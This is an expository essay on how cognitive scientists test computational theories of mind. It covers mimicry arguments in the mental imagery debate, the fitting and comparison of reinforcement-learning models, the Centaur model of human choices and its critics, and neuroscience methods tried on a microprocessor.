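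Each method has its own assumptions, so Townsend recommends using several. *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) lists three other properties that psychologists have often confused with whether a process is serial or parallel: when it stops, whether its parts affect one another, and how much capacity it has. An answer for one task also does not settle the question for another. In experiments that Townsend reviews, people seemed to compare simple patterns in parallel but complex ones serially.

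### Rotating images

Psychologists have found it harder to agree about mental imagery, where they disagree about what the procedure works on. Nearly everyone accepts that people have the experience of seeing things in their mind's eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes that experience from the picture-like representations that some theorists use to explain it, and the dispute is about the representations.

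Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight people pairs of drawings of angular objects made of cubes. The objects in each pair either had the same shape or were mirror images, and one could be turned relative to the other. When the shapes were the same, people took about a second to recognise this if the objects were aligned, and between four and six seconds if they were 180 degrees apart. The time rose linearly with the angle, by roughly one second for every 60 degrees. It made no difference whether the object was turned in the plane of the page or in depth, although turning in depth changes a drawing much more. The obvious explanation is that people turn a mental image of one object until it matches the other.

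Stephen Kosslyn developed the idea into a theory on which mental images are depictive, meaning that each part of the image stands for a part of the object and distances within the image correspond to distances on the object. In an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1978, people memorised a map of an island with seven landmarks, then pictured it, focused on one landmark and moved an imaginary speck to another. The further apart the two landmarks were on the map, the longer this took.

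Zenon Pylyshyn thought that people could produce such times without any inner picture. He held that images, like other thoughts, consist of sentence-like descriptions. When people are asked to scan an imagined map, he argued, they believe they are imitating what would happen if they scanned a real one. They know that a longer journey takes longer, even if they cannot say so, so they wait longer before answering. Pylyshyn called this tacit knowledge.

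### Anderson's mimicry argument

The psychologist John Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour could never settle the dispute. His argument starts from the fact that a representation, such as a list or a picture, predicts no behaviour without a process that uses it, so an experiment always tests the two together.

Anderson divides any theory of this kind into three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal state, T turns one internal state into another, and D turns the final state into a response. With a single transformation, the response is:

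R = D(T(E(S)))

Take a rival theory with a different kind of representation, and let f be a rule that translates each state in the first theory into a state in the second. Its reverse, f⁻¹, translates back again. Now build the rival's processes like this:

- To encode, apply E and then f.
- To transform, apply f⁻¹, then T, then f.
- To respond, apply f⁻¹ and then D.

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, leaving D(T(E(S))), so the rival gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. It also goes through a matching state at every stage, so it can match the original's timing if each stage takes as long as the corresponding stage in the original.

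Anderson works through an example in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid a few degrees at a time until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the rival theory, the mind stores a list of facts about the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, including the angle of the whole letter's tilt, and changes that one number by a few degrees at a time. Both theories predict that people will take longer with letters that are tilted more. Anderson argues that assuming the mind changes the number gradually, when it could reset it at once, is no more arbitrary than assuming it turns a picture gradually.

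The argument needs several assumptions. The translation must preserve every distinction the first theory makes, so a list that recorded only "a tilted R" could not stand in for the grid. A computer must also be able to carry out the translation in both directions. The rival may have to run faster, since it must translate back, transform and translate forward in no more time than the first theory takes for a single transformation. Anderson allowed this because so little was known about the speed of the brain's basic operations. The data must also be behavioural. Anderson thought decisive evidence from the brain could settle the question, but he didn't expect any.

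### Replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argues that Anderson's theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five errors he lists is the idea that a propositional theory deserves as much credit as a picture theory once it can account for the same data. He also argues that the choice of representation can change performance qualitatively.

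Comparing speeds is a good way to look for that difference. Suppose that translating a figure takes time for every line in it, whereas turning a picture takes the same time however many lines it has. To match the time taken to turn a picture, a rival that translated would have to work ten times faster on a figure with ten times as many lines, and no fixed increase in its speed would be enough for every figure. Evidence that people turn complicated figures as fast as simple ones would therefore count against a theory that requires extra time for each line. Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny reported in 1976 that people took no longer with 24-point shapes than with 6-point ones. Anderson wasn't convinced, because the wrong answers for the complicated shapes differed from the right one at more points, so people could have done equally well by remembering a smaller share of the shape.

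Even if the result stands, it excludes only rival theories in which translation requires extra processing. It doesn't exclude the theory in which the mind changes one number, because that theory involves no translation.

Pylyshyn replied in "Validating computational models" (1979) and returned to the subject in a 1988 talk. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, objects to treating response times as just more output for a theory to reproduce. Two theories might both predict every response and when it occurs, but one gets the times from an equation, while in the other they depend on how many operations the process performs. Pylyshyn argues that any psychologist would prefer the second theory because it explains the times.

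The objection is strong against a rival theory whose speeds someone has adjusted to fit the data, but it also applies to the picture theory. A mind that stores an image as a grid of squares need not turn it slowly through every angle in between, since a computer can redraw a grid at its new angle in one step. If gradual turning is an extra assumption in both theories, the rotation times do not support one over the other. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

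### Strong equivalence

Two procedures are *weakly equivalent* if they always give the same output for the same input, as do the two Buller describes for the imaginary computer. On Buller's definition, they are *strongly equivalent* if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and occur in the same order. The computer's two procedures are not strongly equivalent because one has an extra step. When cognitive scientists say that a model explains how people do something, they are claiming that it is strongly equivalent to the procedure people use.

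By Buller's definition, though, Anderson's two theories of letter rotation are also strongly equivalent, because each position of the grid corresponds to one value of the angle and the two change together. Anderson was somewhat sympathetic to the view that the distinction between such models is then almost meaningless. To say that one is right and the other wrong, we need to know the mind's basic operations, including whether turning a grid is one of them.

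Pylyshyn calls the set of basic operations the *functional architecture*. It is like the instructions built into a computer's processor, which programs use but can't change. He counts a model as strongly equivalent to a person only if it carries out the same algorithm using the same basic operations. He proposed two tests for strong equivalence.

One test of whether a model follows the same procedure as a person is to compare the resources they use. If some problems take people longer than others, the model should need more steps for those problems, though it needn't run at human speed. A program that did Sternberg's digit task by looking up each digit in a table would give all the right answers but fail the test, because its times wouldn't rise with the length of the list as people's do.

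Buller argues that this evidence depends on the unstated assumption that the same kind of step takes about the same time whenever it occurs. Otherwise, counting steps wouldn't predict how long a procedure takes. If a comparison could be any of several quite different brain processes, for example, a procedure with more steps might be faster. Buller concludes that kinds of computational state have to correspond to kinds of brain state, and that research on mental procedures must be done together with research on the brain. This needn't rule out multiple realization, the occurrence of one kind of mental state in physically different systems. A comparison could be one kind of process in human brains and another in silicon, as long as it was reasonably uniform within each.

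The second test is *cognitive penetrability*. If how an operation works changes rationally with what a person believes or wants, it isn't part of the architecture, and the theorist has to explain it by the person's knowledge. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads on the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. That suggests fixed machinery is at work. Deciding whether to take an umbrella, by contrast, depends on almost anything you believe about the weather.

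Pylyshyn applied the test to imagined maps. When he asked people to imagine a light going off at one landmark and coming on at another, instead of a speck moving between them, their response times no longer rose with distance. If an inner picture forced people to cross the space between two points, a change of instructions shouldn't have removed the effect. His opponents can reply that people who imagined the lights weren't scanning, so the experiment shows that scanning is optional, not that its speed depends on belief. In 1982 Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker briefly showed people some dots, then an arrow, and asked whether the arrow pointed at where a dot had been. Nobody mentioned images or scanning, yet people took longer when the dot was further away. This is hard to explain as people doing what they thought the experimenter wanted, though they may have been moving their attention across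 the real screen rather than an image.

### Evidence from the brain and from people without imagery

Anderson thought that if we found a picture of an object laid out as a grid on the surface of the brain, it would be unreasonable to explain the finding away. The first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes is a little like this. It is laid out as a distorted map of the visual field, so neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring patches of tissue. Kosslyn and colleagues (1994) describe activity in the middle of the occipital lobe, where much of this area lies, while people formed mental images. Imagining large objects and small ones activated different places. The researchers also collected response times in the scanner to check that people were using images.

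Activity alone doesn't show that the area helps with the task. In 1999 Kosslyn and others tested whether it does by applying magnetic pulses to the back of people's heads, which temporarily disrupts the cortex underneath. Afterwards people were slower to compare patterns of stripes, both when they looked at them and when they imagined them, so the area probably contributes to both seeing and imagining. This is better evidence about where some of the processing happens than about its format, because it doesn't show that another part of the brain uses the layout as a picture, for example by reading distances off it. Some people with severe damage to the area can also still do tasks that seem to need imagery.

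People who can't form voluntary visual images, a condition called aphantasia, provide a different kind of test. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes the patient MX, who suddenly became unable to picture his wife's face. On a rotation task he was as accurate as a comparison group of ten people of similar age and occupation. Their response times rose with the angle as usual, up to a dip at 180 degrees, while his rose only as far as 40 degrees and then stayed nearly flat until 160. He said that he was comparing the angles between the objects by eye. The difference in procedure was evident from his response times but not from his answers.

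His case isn't quite typical. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that people with the condition usually match or exceed others in accuracy on rotation tasks, though several studies found that they took longer. One explanation is that they use slower, non-visual strategies. Another, which *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* discusses, is that they form images but aren't conscious of them. *Imagine, and you will find* reports that Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found evidence for the first explanation. They showed a different picture to each eye, which makes people see the two alternately. Imagining one of the pictures beforehand usually makes it more likely to appear first, but it had no such effect on people with aphantasia. That supports a lack of images, at least for that task, but doesn't rule out a slower unconscious process in other tasks.

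Different procedures can also produce the same pattern of response times. *Uncovering the cognitive processes underlying mental rotation* reports an experiment in which people mentally rotated either the left-hand figure or the right-hand one. With both strategies, response times rose almost linearly with the angle between the figures. Neither speed nor accuracy distinguished the strategies, but eye movements were enough to identify which one people were using.

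### What remains undetermined

Experiments on responses and their timing cannot distinguish two models that match at every stage, unless something else limits what counts as a basic operation. Researchers can simply assume such a limit, and in much of the imagery debate each side rejects the other's assumptions. They can also try to support a limit with evidence, by using one set of tasks to determine the basic operations and their speeds, then applying them unchanged to other tasks. Nobody has done this well enough to show whether the images behind the response times in Shepard and Metzler's mental rotation experiment are pictures, descriptions or something else.

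Psychologists have made more progress on the serial-parallel question, because they know which models mimic which and have experiments that separate many of them. But the equivalence theorems show that response times can't separate some pairs, and defenders of Sternberg's scan still argue with its critics about whether the critics' experiments used the same task. Psychologists also can't assume that everyone follows the same procedure, or that one person always does, as MX and the children who added in several different ways show.

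Anderson concluded from his argument that psychologists would do better to build a complete model of imagery and try to refute it than to decide between pictures and propositions in general. A model can be wrong even if other models predict the same behaviour, and an experiment that refutes it refutes them too. In 1978 no model came close to explaining all the results.

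## How computational models of behaviour are fitted, compared and rejected

Modellers of learning and decision-making now mostly follow Anderson's recommendation to build a complete model and try to refute it. They write a theory as equations that give a probability for each choice a person could make, and compare those probabilities with the choices people made. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain the method with a game that many laboratories use. A player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, A and B. Each machine gives one point or nothing, and the player can learn how likely it is to give a point only by playing.

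### Two models of one player

The simplest model of learning keeps a value for each machine, which is roughly an estimate of how often it pays. After each play, the value of the chosen machine moves part of the way towards the result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The reward is 1 or 0, and the difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the value moves. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published this rule in 1972 to describe how animals learn.

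The model also needs a rule that turns values into choices. The usual one is called softmax, and for two machines it is:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here e is about 2.718, and β sets how closely the choices follow the values. If β is 0, the player chooses at random. If β is very large, the player almost always takes the machine with the higher value.

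A rival model has two learning rates, α₊ for results that are better than expected and α₋ for results that are worse. Someone with a small α₋ learns little from worse results, so they would be slow to give up on a machine that used to pay.

In an invented example, a player chooses A four times in a row and gets a win, nothing, nothing and a win. The values of A and B both start at 0.5, and β is 4. The one-rate model has α = 0.4, and the two-rate model has α₊ = 0.4 and α₋ = 0.1. After the first win, both models raise A's value to 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7, so the probability of choosing A again is 69%. When the second choice wins nothing, the one-rate model lowers A's value to 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.42. That is below B's value, which is still 0.5 because the player hasn't tried B. The two-rate model lowers A's value only to 0.63.

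| Play | Result | One rate: value of A | One rate: chance of choosing A | Two rates: value of A | Two rates: chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | Nothing | 0.70 | 69% | 0.70 | 69% |
| 3 | Nothing | 0.42 | 42% | 0.63 | 63% |
| 4 | Win | 0.25 | 27% | 0.57 | 57% |

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the player's whole sequence of choices. For the one-rate model it is 0.50 × 0.69 × 0.42 × 0.27, or 3.9%. For the two-rate model it is 12.3%, about three times as high. Over hundreds of plays these products become too small for a computer to handle accurately, so modellers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The total, called the log-likelihood, is always negative or zero, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

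Fitting a model means finding the parameter values with the highest likelihood. A computer tries values and moves towards better ones. The search can get stuck at values that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall, so Wilson and Collins recommend starting it from many different points.

Fitting the models to only four plays gives implausible results. The one-rate model can't give the choices a likelihood above 6.25%, which is what random choice would give. The two-rate model can get as close as you like to 50%, the highest possible likelihood when the values start out equal, but only with an α₋ of zero and an enormous β. Those parameters describe a player who ignores every failure and never makes a careless choice, and four plays are too few to justify believing that about anyone.

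### Testing the method on made-up players

To find out how much data is enough, modellers simulate players with known parameters, such as learning rates, fit the model to those players' choices, and check whether the fitted values match the true ones. This test is called parameter recovery. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players, who each played 1,000 times on machines that paid 20% and 80% of the time. The fitted values were mostly close to the true ones, though β was reliable only between about 1 and 10. Above that range a player takes the better-valued machine nearly every time, so raising β further hardly changes the choices.

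If recovery fails, the experiment can't measure the parameter, however well the model fits. For example, an experiment in which players almost never lose would provide little information about α₋. Successful recovery shows only that the method would work if the model were true. Wilson and Collins call this a best case, since real minds are probably much more complicated than any of the models.

Model recovery applies the same check to the choice between models. Modellers simulate players with each model, fit every model to every player, and count how often the comparison selects the model that generated the data. Wilson and Collins did this with five models, from random button-pressing to a learner with four parameters. When the players' choices were fairly noisy, the most complicated model was selected for only 30% of the players it had generated. If all five models were equally plausible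 beforehand, there was a 97% chance that a player assigned to that model had come from it. For the random model the chance was only 54%, because noisy learners often look random.

Researchers now often report model recovery, which is how often a comparison picks the model that generated a set of simulated data. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* compares a "perceptual" model with a "value" model of how people generalise from bad experiences. The researchers simulated 120 data sets from each model, and the comparison picked the right one for 101 of the perceptual sets and 104 of the value sets. It was therefore wrong about one time in seven, even though one of the two models was exactly true of each data set. Model recovery can't show that either model is true of people, because a third model that nobody included could have produced the real data.

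### Penalties for flexibility

The one-rate model is a special case of the two-rate model, in which α₊ and α₋ are equal. The two-rate model therefore always fits at least as well. Even if the player has only one learning rate, the extra parameter can fit noise. Wilson and Collins describe an extreme case, a model with one parameter for each choice, which would fit perfectly but explain nothing because it only records what the player chose.

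Two common scores correct for this by charging for parameters. If k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and LL the log-likelihood of the best fit, then:

AIC = 2k − 2 × LL

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × LL

Researchers prefer the model with the lower score. Suppose a player makes 200 choices. The one-rate model has two parameters and a best log-likelihood of −100, and the two-rate model has three parameters and a best log-likelihood of −98.

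| | One rate | Two rates | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −100 | −98 | Two rates |
| AIC | 204 | 202 | Two rates |
| BIC | 210.6 | 211.9 | One rate |

The scores favour different models because BIC adds a penalty of 5.3 for an extra parameter when there are 200 choices, and AIC always adds 2. AIC estimates which model will predict new data better, and BIC roughly estimates which is more probable given the data. Wilson and Collins suggest using model recovery to see which score picks the right model in a given experiment. Looking at the size of the difference also helps. Here the model with one rate gives a choice a typical probability of 60.7%, and the model with two rates gives it 61.3%.

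Counting parameters is a crude way to measure flexibility, since two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how many patterns they can fit. Cross-validation avoids counting by fitting each model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest, where having fitted the noise in the first part doesn't help. In a learning experiment, each choice depends on everything the player has learned so far, so modellers hold out whole games or whole people instead of random choices. Cross-validation reveals when a model has fitted noise, but not when it predicts a real regularity for the wrong reason, because the regularity will be in the held-out data too.

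### Running the model on its own

Suppose the player just tends to repeat recent choices, win or lose, without learning. In Wilson and Collins's version, a machine's habit strength starts at 0, moves towards 1 each time the player chooses that machine, and moves towards 0 each time the player chooses the other. If it moves 40% of the way each time, and β is 3, the habit model gives the four choices of A probabilities of 50%, 77%, 87% and 91%. Its likelihood is 30.6%, far higher than that of either learning model in the table, though it doesn't use the wins and failures.

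Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, show that relying on fit alone can mislead. They simulated a player who learned from rewards in a game where the good option became the bad one partway through. Then they fitted a habit model and a model that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a failure. The habit model fitted better by every score because the simulated player often repeated choices. But when they ran the habit model by itself, it never learned to switch, since rewards don't affect it. They concluded that modellers should reject a model that can't generate the behaviour they want to explain, however well it fits.

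A model can fit well and still fail this test because of how modellers calculate the likelihood. To predict choice 50, they give the model the player's real first 49 choices. A habit model can therefore predict B once the player has switched to B a few times. In a simulation, the model's only input is its own earlier choices, so it has to produce the switch itself.

Simulation also reveals when a fitted model performs a task better than the player whose choices it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins describe a task with three pictures and three buttons, in which each picture has one correct button. They simulated a "blind" player who ignored the pictures, then fitted a model that takes the pictures into account to that player's choices. The model predicted the blind player's choices better than those of a player who used the pictures, because the blind player was less erratic. But when they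 ran the fitted model, it learned the task much better than the blind player had.

A good test of the two learning models would be to stop machine A from paying. Suppose a player values A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and keeps choosing A. With a single learning rate of 0.4, the value of A drops below B's after three failures in a row. With an α₋ of 0.1, it takes fourteen. The habit model predicts that the failures will make no difference. A researcher could fit the learning rates before the change and then see which prediction comes true.

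Passing a simulation test doesn't prove that the player uses the model's procedure, because a different procedure can produce the same behaviour (mimicry). Nobody has a rule for how closely a simulation must match the behaviour to count as a success, either. Oude Maatman argues more generally, in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, that writing theories as equations doesn't solve psychology's main problem, which is that the data rule out too few theories. That seems right, though equations make it easier to see which theories remain and what they disagree about.

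### How much a good fit is worth

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that many psychologists were wrong to treat a close fit as strong evidence for a theory. A reader also needs to know three things: what results the theory could not have fitted, how variable the data are, and whether the results the theory rules out were ever likely. The variability matters because very noisy data can't contradict much. The earlier example of ten models illustrates the argument numerically, since the framework could fit any result and so gained no support from fitting one.

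Roberts and Pashler also said they knew of no lasting theory whose initial support came only from good fits of this kind. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied with six examples, three from psychology and three from other sciences, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accept the cases from other sciences as good practice, because it was clear what those theories ruled out and the data could easily have contradicted them. They find the psychological examples flawed and conclude there may be no examples at all.

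The two sides agree about Kepler, so they disagree mostly about the history of psychology. Roberts and Pashler's historical challenge is hard to meet fairly, because a theory that lasts usually gains other kinds of support, and it's difficult to say afterwards what the fits alone contributed. Their logical point, however, doesn't depend on the history.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed a similar idea into a general standard: a hypothesis passes a *severe* test only if the test would probably have shown it to be false if it were false. Fitting the two-rate model to a player's choices isn't a severe test, since the model can also fit a player with one learning rate, and can partly fit a player who chooses out of habit. Predicting in advance that the player will give up on A after about fourteen failures is a much more severe test, because the other kinds of player would do something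 different.

Popov (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which psychologists should be convinced by a theory of memory only when it makes precise predictions about individual people in any new memory task, without refitting its parameters to that task. No theory of memory comes close to meeting it. However, a model could in principle meet this standard without giving anyone any idea of how memory works. In 2025 psychologists began arguing about a model that raises this problem.

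### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out 160 experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The researchers started with Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and kept those parameters fixed. They then added 0.15% as many new parameters and trained only those to predict the choices in the transcripts.

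Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the people and tested on data from the other 10%. Each model was scored by its average negative log-likelihood per choice, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A planning game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A game with three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

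The first row means that Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialist models, which include reinforcement learning models like the ones above. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. The last two rows are for experiments outside the training data. The training data included the planning game with a story about spaceships, which the new experiment replaced with one about magic carpets. The training data included no game with exactly three machines.

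Centaur's advantage over the specialist models is real, but some of it comes from how those models were fitted. Modellers normally fit a learning model to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues gave each specialist model one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur has the record of the person's session so far, so it can in effect adapt to a player who is unusually stubborn or careless. For new experiments, the specialist models kept the parameters fitted to the most similar experiment in the training data. In the game with three machines, random guessing would score 1.10, so a score of 0.98 suggests that the borrowed parameters were nearly useless there.

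Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur by itself on three tasks, as Palminteri and colleagues recommend. In a slot-machine game, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average against 52.8) and had a similar tendency to try options it had less information about. In the planning game, some simulated players repeated choices that had been rewarded, some worked out which first step led where, and some did a mixture, as people do. In the third task, Centaur predicted other players' decisions and was right 64% of the time about human players but only 35% about artificial ones, much like the people in the original study.

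### What the critics tried

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed parts of the transcripts to see what Centaur relied on. They report that much of its advantage over the specialist models came from patterns in people's sequences of choices. Centaur still did better than those models when the transcripts didn't describe any task, but it did worse on some other tasks when the record of earlier choices was missing.

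Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best. In one, people learn which kinds of tree grow well in two gardens, and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. Liu and Ding changed the transcripts in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the transcript contained.
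- They deleted everything except the choices themselves.

Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks both without the instructions and with the misleading ones, and on two tasks when given only the choices. It did better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, though they add that their results don't show the general approach is wrong.

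Their second change is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and Ding scored Centaur on how well it predicted real people, who had followed the real instructions, so a good predictor would ignore an order that contradicted the rest of the transcript. Deleting only the instructions isn't very informative either, because the record of a trial still mentions the tree, the garden, the key the person pressed and the points they missed, from which you can work out most of the task. Centaur's success when it had nothing but the choices is much harder to explain away. It could not have been modelling how people think about trees, because the transcripts no longer mentioned any. The result is also a problem for the specialist models. If past choices alone predict people better than a theory of the task does, the theory leaves out something that people do, probably something like the habits that Palminteri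 and colleagues warned about.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that nobody had severely tested Centaur, and that it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Their clearest example is memory for digits. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could recall up to 256, according to a news report in *Science* quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). According to a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, it repeated lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, and when it failed it lost the whole list, whereas people usually lose part of it. A supporter could reply that Centaur's training data contained only short lists and that more data would fix the problem. It might, but then the limit would come from the data, and a theory of memory should explain why people have that limit.

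Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, press this objection further. Theories such as Soar and ACT-R can't produce some kinds of behaviour. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, for instance, or an action to grow stronger when it brings no reward. Centaur could probably learn to predict creatures that behaved in these ways if someone trained it on their choices. Orr and colleagues therefore describe it as a step towards a unified model of *behaviour*, without cognition. They also note that Binz and colleagues never gave people the written versions of the experiments, which would be an easy check to run, so nobody knows whether people who read a description of each trial behave like those who did the original task.

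*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that judging Centaur requires knowing how its training data were put together, since its good scores might partly reflect peculiarities of those data.

Binz and colleagues' original paper already addresses some of this criticism. The simulations show that Centaur can produce human-like behaviour without a person's choices to copy, at least in those three tasks, and its failure to predict artificial players shows that it doesn't predict every kind of player equally well. The paper doesn't address the results on digits. Binz and colleagues had not responded to Live Science's questions about the criticism when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* in May 2026. Orr and colleagues point out that a 2024 draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but that the published version doesn't make such a strong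 claim.

### Models that machines propose

Other researchers use machine learning to find models that people can understand. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained very small recurrent networks on the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. These networks carry a few numbers forward from one choice to the next. Networks with one to four units often predicted the choices better than the usual cognitive models, and about as well as much larger networks.

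Networks this small are also easy to inspect. With a single unit, you can graph how much its one number changes after a win or a failure against the number's current value. Each of the learning models above would give straight lines that fall as the value rises. In the one-rate model, the lines for wins and failures have the same slope. In the two-rate model they have different slopes, and in the habit model the two lines are the same. Researchers can train the network and see from the graph which model the player resembles, without choosing one beforehand. If the lines are curved, they have found something that none of the three models allows.

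A Google DeepMind team led by Pablo Samuel Castro used a language model to write candidate theories as short computer programs, keep the ones that fit best and vary them. In 2025 the team reported that the resulting programs predicted the behaviour of people, rats and fruit flies on a reward-learning task better than the best existing models.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to help find a model of people's choices in an earlier experiment. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts who differed in reliability. Binz and colleagues first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation, which was that people count the positive ratings and go by the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but its AIC of 181.7 was still much worse than Centaur's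 72.5. They then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a better expert. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the AIC to 71.7, as good as Centaur's, and the resulting model can be written on one line.

They conclude that people combine simple rules of thumb and don't use a weighted-additive strategy, in which each expert's rating counts for a fixed amount. That conclusion may be too strong. In their equations, counting positive ratings gives the experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and relying on the best expert gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Averaging the two scores equally would give weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, which is also a weighted-additive strategy. The version they rejected had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7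 and 0.6. This is a small case of mimicry, and it shows that even a readable model needs careful interpretation. They also revised the model after looking at the choices it had missed, so it needs a test on a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

### When a prediction is also an explanation

Brun, Konsman and Polger (2024), in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, recall a standard example from the philosophy of science. You can predict the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, or the length of the shadow from the height, equally well, but only the height explains the shadow, not the other way round.

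David Kaplan and Carl Craver propose that a model explains a system only if the model's parts correspond to parts of the system. By that standard, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for a firing neuron didn't explain anything until biologists discovered the membrane channels that the variables correspond to. Many scientists find this too strict, since useful explanations often leave out or simplify the parts. But the computational theory of mind, as an explanatory theory, needs some version of the requirement, because a model whose steps correspond to nothing in the person isn't evidence about which computations the person performs.

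Centaur currently does badly on this standard. It predicts the next piece of text in a transcript, and nobody has shown that the steps it takes to do so match the steps people take. Orr and colleagues point out that it spends the same time on every response, which people don't do. Binz and colleagues can predict people's response times from how uncertain Centaur is, but they use a separately fitted formula, so the times don't come from the number of steps Centaur takes. Pylyshyn's objection to theories that get their times from an equation therefore applies. Binz and colleagues themselves call turning Centaur into a theory the next step. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, they plan to look inside it for patterns that correspond to particular ways of making decisions. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*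 describes the risk that scientists who couldn't understand the brain will end up unable to understand the model either.

A model that explains nothing can still be very useful in the search for an explanation. Wilson and Collins note that modellers usually don't know how well anyone could predict a player, because people are partly unpredictable. A likelihood of 60% per choice might be the best possible, or the theory might be missing much of what could be predicted. Centaur helps because whatever it predicts is predictable. If a simple theory predicts much worse than Centaur, there is more to explain, as with the expert ratings. If it predicts equally well, the remaining errors may just be noise.

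The learning models have an advantage over Centaur because each parameter represents something about the player that researchers could check separately. If people have a separate learning rate for disappointments, some drug, illness or injury might change α₋ without changing α₊ or β. If nothing ever changed one parameter without the others, the two-rate model might still predict choices very well, but there would be little reason to think that the brain keeps the two rates separate.

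## Evidence from the nervous system

A claim that a circuit computes something implies what researchers should find when they interfere with the brain. To support the claim, they have to identify the computation's inputs and output and show that the proposed rule produces that output from those inputs. It isn't enough to find cells that are active while an animal solves a problem, or to find that the animal fails without them. The best evidence comes from changing an input inside the brain and getting the particular wrong answer that the rule predicts.

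### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much the usual methods of neuroscience reveal without a hypothesis of that kind. They studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in Atari's games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and does something simple, such as adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors while the chip starts up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

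In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording imitated the experiments in which neuroscientists destroy part of a brain. They jammed a microprocessor's transistors in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any one of another 186 stopped exactly one. Each of these 186 does a small job, such as helping to add two digits, that isn't specific to any game. Calling the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be a mistake, though similar results in a brain might tempt a neuroscientist to label cells that way.

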